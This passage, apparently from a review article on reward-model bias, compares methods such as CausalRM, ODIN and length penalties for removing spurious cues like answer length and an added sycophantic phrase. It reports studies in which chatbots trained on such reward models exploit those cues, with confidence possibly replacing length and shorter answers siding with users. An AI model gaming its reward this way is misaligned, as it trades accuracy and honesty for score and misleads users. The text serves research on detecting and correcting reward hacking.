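CausalRM was more accurate than the standard reward model at predicting which answer was preferred. On new examples from the training sources, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.1% for mathematics and from 70.6% to 72.3% for dialogue. On other datasets, it rose from 83.0% to 85.6% and from 59.7% to 62.3%. Language models trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of mathematics problems from the training sources, compared with 67.8% for those trained with the standard reward model.

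For the length test, Yang and colleagues grouped correct mathematics solutions by length and compared the average reward of each group. The standard deviation between groups was only 0.03 for CausalRM. The other reward models tended to penalize long solutions, so this test provides little evidence about the usual preference for padding.

In the sycophancy experiment, 80% of preferred training answers and 20% of rejected ones had the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" added. Choosing the answer with the phrase, and guessing when both or neither had it, would be right for 80% of these pairs. This is more accurate than the standard model was when trained on unaltered data. In the test set, 30% of answers had the phrase, regardless of quality. The standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on unaltered data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

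That is a surprisingly good result, because nothing in the objective identifies the phrase as irrelevant. The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, show which parts matter:

| Version | Mathematics, training sources | Mathematics, other datasets | Dialogue with the phrase, training source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% |
| No division of the features | 66.1% | 82.5% | 66.8% |
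| No reconstruction | 68.5% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| No adversary | 67.0% | 81.5% | 67.3% |
| No KL penalty on z_c | 67.3% | 81.1% | 70.1% |
| No KL penalty on z_n | 64.0% | 81.6% | 63.9% |
| No KL penalties | 60.4% | 74.6% | 46.0% |

Removing the adversary also increased the variation with length from 0.03 to 0.13, so the adversary clearly helps. But the penalty on z_c, which should do the most to filter out the phrase, made little difference in the last column. Most of these changes also lowered accuracy on ordinary mathematics, so the method may help mainly by making training more stable.

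Yang and colleagues show that CausalRM responds more to content than a standard reward model does. When they replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one and left the rest of the solution unchanged, the reward fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the standard model. They also prove that the relevant features can be recovered, but the proof assumes that the learned features already stay the same across environments where the irrelevant features vary, which the training objective doesn't enforce.

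### Simpler remedies

**A separate length head.** *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts two linear heads on the same representation and trains the sum of their scores to predict preferences. An extra loss encourages one head's score to correlate with length and the other's not to. The developer discards the length head before training the chatbot. In the paper's experiments, this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and worked better than subtracting a penalty for each token. But in Yang and colleagues' mathematics tests, ODIN was only slightly more accurate than the standard model, and its reward varied more with length than CausalRM's (0.12 against 0.03).

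**Correlation penalties.** Other methods add the correlation between reward and a cue to the loss of a single reward head. They are simple, but the penalty could miss a preference for medium-length answers over both short and long ones. They can still be enough for a simple cue. In Li and colleagues' format test, one such method did as well as DIR, with preferences of 50.5% for bold text and 53.0% for lists.

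Makar and colleagues applied an MMD penalty, a form of distribution matching, to confounder groups. The same penalty can compare short answers with long ones. It can detect nonlinear relationships, but Li and colleagues warn that it may erase real differences in quality. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it did slightly better than ODIN but worse than CausalRM.

A developer can also estimate the effect of length on a trained reward model's scores and subtract it. This takes little compute, but the estimate may not carry over to other data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that such a correction raised the correlation between one model's scores and length from 0.37 to 0.44 on a new dataset.

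### When longer answers are better

An answer can be longer because it is more complete. A proof with all its steps, for example, is longer than a guess. If the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, a reward model that scores it higher in only half of them must be wrong in at least 20% of pairs. Requiring rewards to be unrelated to length therefore discards real information about quality, just as requiring marginal independence does in diagnosis.

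DIR's condition is less strict, because a perfect reward model can meet it if better answers are better by the same margin whether they are longer or shorter. But detailed answers may be better by a wider margin, and a strong penalty would then remove that difference from the model's scores. Removing a cue can also lower accuracy where the cue was right, as DIR's results on RM-Bench's easy pairs show.

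A fixed penalty per token is cruder because it ignores what the extra words contribute. When Li and colleagues subtracted 0.001 from the reward for each token, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 76.0%, versus 83.9% for the baseline. A better test would compare answers of similar quality but different lengths, separately for tasks that need detail and tasks that don't.

### Leakage and cues that nobody labeled

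Neither DIR nor CausalRM reports training a new classifier after the fact, so we don't know how well one could predict the longer answer from DIR's hidden states or detect the added phrase in CausalRM's z_c. For CausalRM, such a test would show whether the encoder removed the phrase or the reward head just learned not to use it.

DIR also doesn't directly address cues without labels. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that suppressing one cue can lead the chatbot to exploit another. They trained a small Llama model with a reward model that favors several questionable features, and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The table gives averages over four training runs.

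| | No penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The model's answers became shorter, less accurate and slightly more confident. The penalty caused these changes, since accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels when the model was trained without it. Confidence may have replaced length as the cue the model exploited, but this is less certain, because confidence rose only four points and the researchers didn't measure how much this reward model favors confident answers.

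Rewarding brevity could also increase sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal dispute. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average than the others. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another cue or removes useful information. The outcome of a correction depends on which answers the chatbot learns to write, and that depends partly on the model it started from. For example, calibrating finished reward models for length lowered the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts. But among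 answers to the same prompt, the correlation became stronger in three of the five models, with shorter answers now scoring higher.

They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a chatbot, or to choose the best of several answers, with at least two different starting models, and measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy before and after the correction. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough of this evidence to show that a correction had worked. Even a full set of measurements would cover only the cues that somebody had thought to include.
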